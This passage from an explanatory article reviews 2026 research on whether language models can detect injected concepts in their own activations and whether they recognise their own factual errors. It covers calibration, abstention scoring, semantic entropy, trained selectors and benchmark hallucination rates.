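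This is a serious failure for a model that is supposed to know where things came from, because the strange instruction was in the prompt. Singh and colleagues are more interested in whether a model represents its own states, which they distinguish from whether it knows where those states came from. A model could represent that it was thinking about bread without any information about why. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large could detect injections without representing any thought.

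Researchers outside Anthropic could not give Claude the same test, because only Anthropic has access to the models Lindsey used. Most of the models in these experiments are not frontier systems, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.1. Lindsey found that Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models, the more capable ones did not consistently do better, so it is hard to predict how today's strongest models would do.

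### What happens inside

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce its answer. They found components, which they called gates, that favour "no" and are most active when there is no injection. In earlier layers, a very large number of other components each respond to certain disturbances, and together they reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers returned the gates to their usual activity during an injection, the model's detection rate fell from about 40% to 10%. If they wrote the beginning of its answer so that it had to name a concept, it still named the right one fairly often. Noticing and naming therefore seem to depend on largely separate parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald had argued from its answers.

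Their results also count against the suspicion that injections simply push a model towards "yes". If a pattern did that, its opposite should push towards "no". The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's, and injected the result and its opposite separately. For 23% of the pairs, the model detected both injections.

The ability to detect injections appears only after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported injections on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had occurred. In another model, OLMo, further training on pairs of better and worse answers helped, but training on good answers alone did not. Models may also be able to detect more than they normally report. Weakening Gemma's learned tendency to refuse made it detect considerably more injections, with some extra false alarms. A small adjustment trained on 400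 concepts raised detection of 100 new ones by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

All this is compatible with what Singh and colleagues found. Macar and colleagues say the mechanism detects anomalies, and a strange prompt might set it off too.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found signs that a model had detected injected concepts even though it answered that it hadn't. The researchers injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, and asked about them afterwards. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers also took hidden states from earlier layers and applied the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. In many of these layers "yes" was much more likely after an injection, but the last few layers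 largely removed the difference. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" in the actual answer rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

As with the probes for truth, finding information in a hidden state doesn't show what the model does with it. Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Their other results suggest that the model could tell little about what they had done to it. It did about as well when they told it, wrongly, that they had retrained its parameters. It did best when they asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and padded the prompt with filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory text reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

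### Seeing and thinking

Some models accept images as well as text, so researchers can check whether they confuse an injected concept with something in a picture. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six such models. On each trial, the model received an image, often plain grey, and filled in three blanks: the main object it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

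Only Gemma 3 27B was clearly more likely to name the injected concept when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind. When it was shown a grey image and the concept was injected while it wrote its answer, it named the concept as a thought, not as something it saw, on 35% of trials. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only 3 times.

Its reports of where a concept came from were much less reliable. The researchers measured the strength of an injection by the size of the added pattern relative to the hidden state. At a strength of 0.1, Gemma never reported the injected concept as something it saw. At 0.2 it did so on 23% of trials, and at 0.4 on 51%. The prompt included a sentence saying that injected thoughts were separate from the image, and when the researchers left it out, the 23% rose to 65%. Showing an unrelated object reduced correct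 reports of the injected thought from 35% to 3%. (In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a visible object had the opposite effect.)

With a differently worded prompt, Gemma also made the reverse mistake, reporting injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures when nothing had been injected. Shown an apple, for instance, it reported the thought "temptation".

The researchers also added patterns at the positions where the model processes the image. These are some of the results with a grey image.

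| What they added, and where | Strength | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept, while the model answered | 0.2 | 23% | 45% |
| A concept, at the image positions | 0.2 | 47% | 0% |
| A random pattern, at the image positions | 0.8 | 0% | 46% |

Injections at the image positions also affected ordinary captions. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Across 108 photographs, 87% of the captions mentioned an injected object that wasn't there.

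The rise from 0% to 51% fits the threshold model of how people tell perception from imagination, in which a mental image seems real if its signal is strong enough. The prompt's effect would fit too if telling the language model that thoughts were separate from the image raised its threshold for saying that it saw something.

But the likeness may be superficial. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to write the word for it, so a strong injection might put that word in the first blank, which asked what the model saw, without the model judging where the concept came from. The order of the blanks mattered, because Gemma stopped reporting injected thoughts correctly when the question about injection came first. Injections at 0.4 and above could also disrupt the format of its answers, which makes the highest figure harder to interpret.

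The table also shows that the reports depended on more than strength. The random pattern was the strongest of the three, yet it led to reports of an injection, not of an object. The two concept injections had the same nominal strength but produced very different reports. They used different layers and different kinds of pattern, so their position may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a single signal with a single criterion would not easily explain the result.

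A better comparison would copy the experiment in which people imagined stripes while faint real stripes appeared. Researchers could inject "dog" while showing the model a barely visible dog, which the study didn't try, and see whether it reported the dog more often than with the picture alone. They would also need to check that the injection hadn't merely made the word "dog" more likely, for example by asking which side of the picture the dog was on.

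## How should we judge whether a model knows its fabrications?

A model that can report an injected concept may still be unable to tell that a birthday it has just given is wrong, so we have to test its answers to find out. Saying that a model knows when it is making things up could mean that it is usually right, that its confidence is calibrated, that its confidence separates its true answers from its false ones, or that it uses this confidence to decide whether to answer. These are four different claims, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

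We can test whether a model is usually right by asking it questions with known answers that it didn't see in training. But we can infer little from high accuracy about the errors that remain. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on its factual test, answering 57% of the questions correctly. Its score was only 20 after subtracting the percentage it got wrong, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrong and declined, or only partly answered, about 6%.

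We measure calibration by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy, but a model can pass this test as judge A did, by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was true. When they rescaled its confidence using 500 other questions, its Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the area under its ROC curve stayed at 0.779, as judge C's would.

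That area measures separation, but it depends heavily on which questions are asked. Suppose a test covers 100 famous people and 100 obscure ones, and a model gets 90 of the famous ones right and 10 of the obscure ones. If its confidence depends only on whether the name is familiar, the ROC area is 0.90, which looks excellent. But the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers within each group, so the area within each group is only 0.5. A fair test should include familiar subjects that the model gets wrong, as with Obama's birthplace, and report the results for them separately.

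A model could also have informative confidence and answer every question anyway. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, test whether models withhold the right answers by letting them decline a question and then making them guess. If a model declines when it should, most of these guesses will be wrong. The researchers compute

targeting = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

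which is 1 if the model withholds all its errors and nothing else, and 0 if it withholds right and wrong answers equally often. On a test weighted towards obscure subjects, they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Errors fell from 53% of the answers it gave to 22%. But it now answered only 29% of the questions, and it withheld 53% of its right answers along with 88% of its wrong ones, a targeting score of 0.35. Llama 3 8B, given the same instruction, answered almost nothing. On a test made up only of obscure names, a model like that would avoid nearly every error and might seem to know its limits very well.

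### Scores in autumn 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis's factual test, which covers 42 topics in fields such as law and health. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Averaged over all the questions, this gives a net score between −100 and 100. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. This is usually much higher than the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and the two are easy to confuse.

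The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy. It uses another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade the answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. It also gives Fable's accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate, from which we can calculate the other figures below.

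| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) When the models attempt a full answer, Fable is wrong about 24% of the time and Carbon about 7%. Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable would score higher, and the two would tie at a penalty of about half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score 45 and Fable 2.

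Carbon may be better at recognising its own errors, or it may just have a higher criterion for answering and decline many questions that it would have got right. We can't tell which without forced guesses like those of Zong and colleagues. A low hallucination rate is even weaker evidence that a model recognises its errors. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can have got at most about 48% of the questions right and must have declined or partly answered about half. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%, on the older set of questions. It is a tiny model that presumably declined nearly everything.

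Models have clearly improved on this test. The best net score on the original questions rose from 4.8 in the paper that introduced them to 44 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hallucination rate of 88%, and although the questions have changed since, they are unlikely to explain the whole drop to Carbon's 11%. (The ranking may not last long, since Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* already lists a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, as the most capable overall.)

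Developers also publish their own figures, sometimes using other definitions. OpenAI's error rates on SimpleQA, for example, are percentages of all questions. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, o4-mini's 75% would become 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 26% would become 33%.

### Asking how sure the model is

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. This works even when only the developer can see the model's hidden states and probabilities. But the model generates its stated confidence by the same process as its answer, and Terven and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that this confidence is often too high.

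Zong and colleagues tried to make stated confidence more useful by also telling models how their answers would be scored. A right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and declining would earn 0.4. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also gave the models a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. For comparison, they ranked the same model's answers by stated confidence and kept only enough of the top ones to match the number of questions it had answered under the scoring rules. On average across three models, the targeting score was 29% higher with the scoring rules and principles than with the best confidence-ranking method.

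GPT-5 mini was an exception. Its confidence became better calibrated, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from about 17 to 10 percentage points, but its choice of which answers to withhold got slightly worse. Of the answers it gave, 36% were wrong, compared with 32% when the researchers kept the answers with the highest stated confidence.

### Asking again

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The wording may vary, so a method by Farquhar and colleagues, which Terven and colleagues describe, first groups together answers that mean the same thing. "3 July" and "the third of July" would count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the disagreement is

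entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the entropy is 2.30. If seven attempts agree on one date and three on another, it is 0.61, and if all ten agree, it is 0.

Semantic entropy is a good way to catch arbitrary guesses, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, gets an entropy of 0. GPT-5 would have scored 0 on most of the errors that Kalai and colleagues' check missed. Answers can also differ without being wrong. Asked to name a city in France, a model might give ten different correct answers. The method also takes several times as much computation as asking once, and usually needs another model to judge which answers mean the same thing.

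### Training a model to abstain

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of teaching Qwen3-14B to abstain. They used the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues recommend, but multiplied the points by 1 − t, where t is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. A right answer therefore scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0.

The first method was reinforcement learning. The model produced several responses to each question, and training favoured those that scored better than the others. The second method left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate "selector", a modified copy of Qwen, to estimate whether an answer was right. The system showed an answer only if this estimate was above t. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

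The researchers tested both methods on new trivia questions and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. For thresholds of 65% and 85%, the table gives the average share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Method | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
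| Best version of reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | 10% | 49% |
| Filter using Qwen's own calibrated confidence | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

On trivia, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The researchers tried four versions of reinforcement learning, but the differences between them varied so much from run to run that none was reliably better. One problem is that if every response to a question is an answer, each loses the same penalty t, which cancels out when training compares them. The model then learns which answer is better, but not whether it should have answered. Penalising errors can still help a lot. In an earlier round of the project, Qwen scored 0.17 higher on trivia after training with a penalty than after training that rewarded only right answers.

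None of the methods did well on NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers the selector let through were right, and at the 85% threshold only 66% were. The system would have scored better by declining every question. The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones better than Qwen's own confidence did, with an ROC area of 0.787 compared with 0.648. Some of what it had learned carried over to the new questions, but the probabilities it assigned to answers were too high.

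Grading mistakes may account for some of this. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it didn't exactly match a listed answer, but a reviewer who later checked 62 of the answers marked wrong judged 40 of them to be right. The researchers did not choose this sample to be representative, so the overall rate of such mistakes could be quite different. After these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true score might be positive.

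Even on trivia, the selector's success is a result of the whole system, not of Qwen alone. It is good evidence that another network can learn to recognise many of Qwen's errors, but Qwen's answers haven't changed. That may not matter to a developer who only wants fewer errors, but it matters for judging whether Qwen's own answers use what it has learned about their accuracy.

### Checking documents

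A model that can search the web has a fairly independent check on its answers, like the interns' call log, but the check only helps if the model searches. If the model is confident whenever a name is familiar, it may answer without searching in exactly the cases where it is most likely to repeat an error.

A model that searches for an answer also has to judge what it finds. A search for Adam Kalai's birthday might return a page about a different Adam Kalai, or one with a date that another language model made up. The model can also misread an accurate document.

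People who test models with documents have to decide how much of this to check. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, developed with the company Harvey, in which models read case documents and write memos and other papers. Each paper is compared with those documents, and a material fabrication means it gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The pass-or-fail checks in AA-Briefcase, the company's test of business projects, are less demanding. The grading model sees only the finished work and is told to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation can pass.

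### Beyond the tested questions

An answer that passes a check is also less trustworthy if the model is rarely right. Suppose a filter lets through 90% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones get through, so 95% of what we see is right. If it gets only 30 right, 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones get through, so only 66% is right, even though the filter separates right from wrong answers as well as before. This probably explains part of the selector's trouble with NQ-Open, where only 26% of untrained Qwen's answers were right, compared with 57% on trivia.

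The size of the test matters too. A model that answers 100 questions without a mistake might still have an error rate of 3%, since a model with that rate would get all 100 right about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that later questions come from the same source as the first hundred.

A good result therefore justifies trusting a model on questions like those in the test, to about the degree the test measured, but it does not show that the model can recognise truth in general. A law firm that wants to ask a model about filing deadlines should test it on filing deadlines, including some that changed after its training ended.
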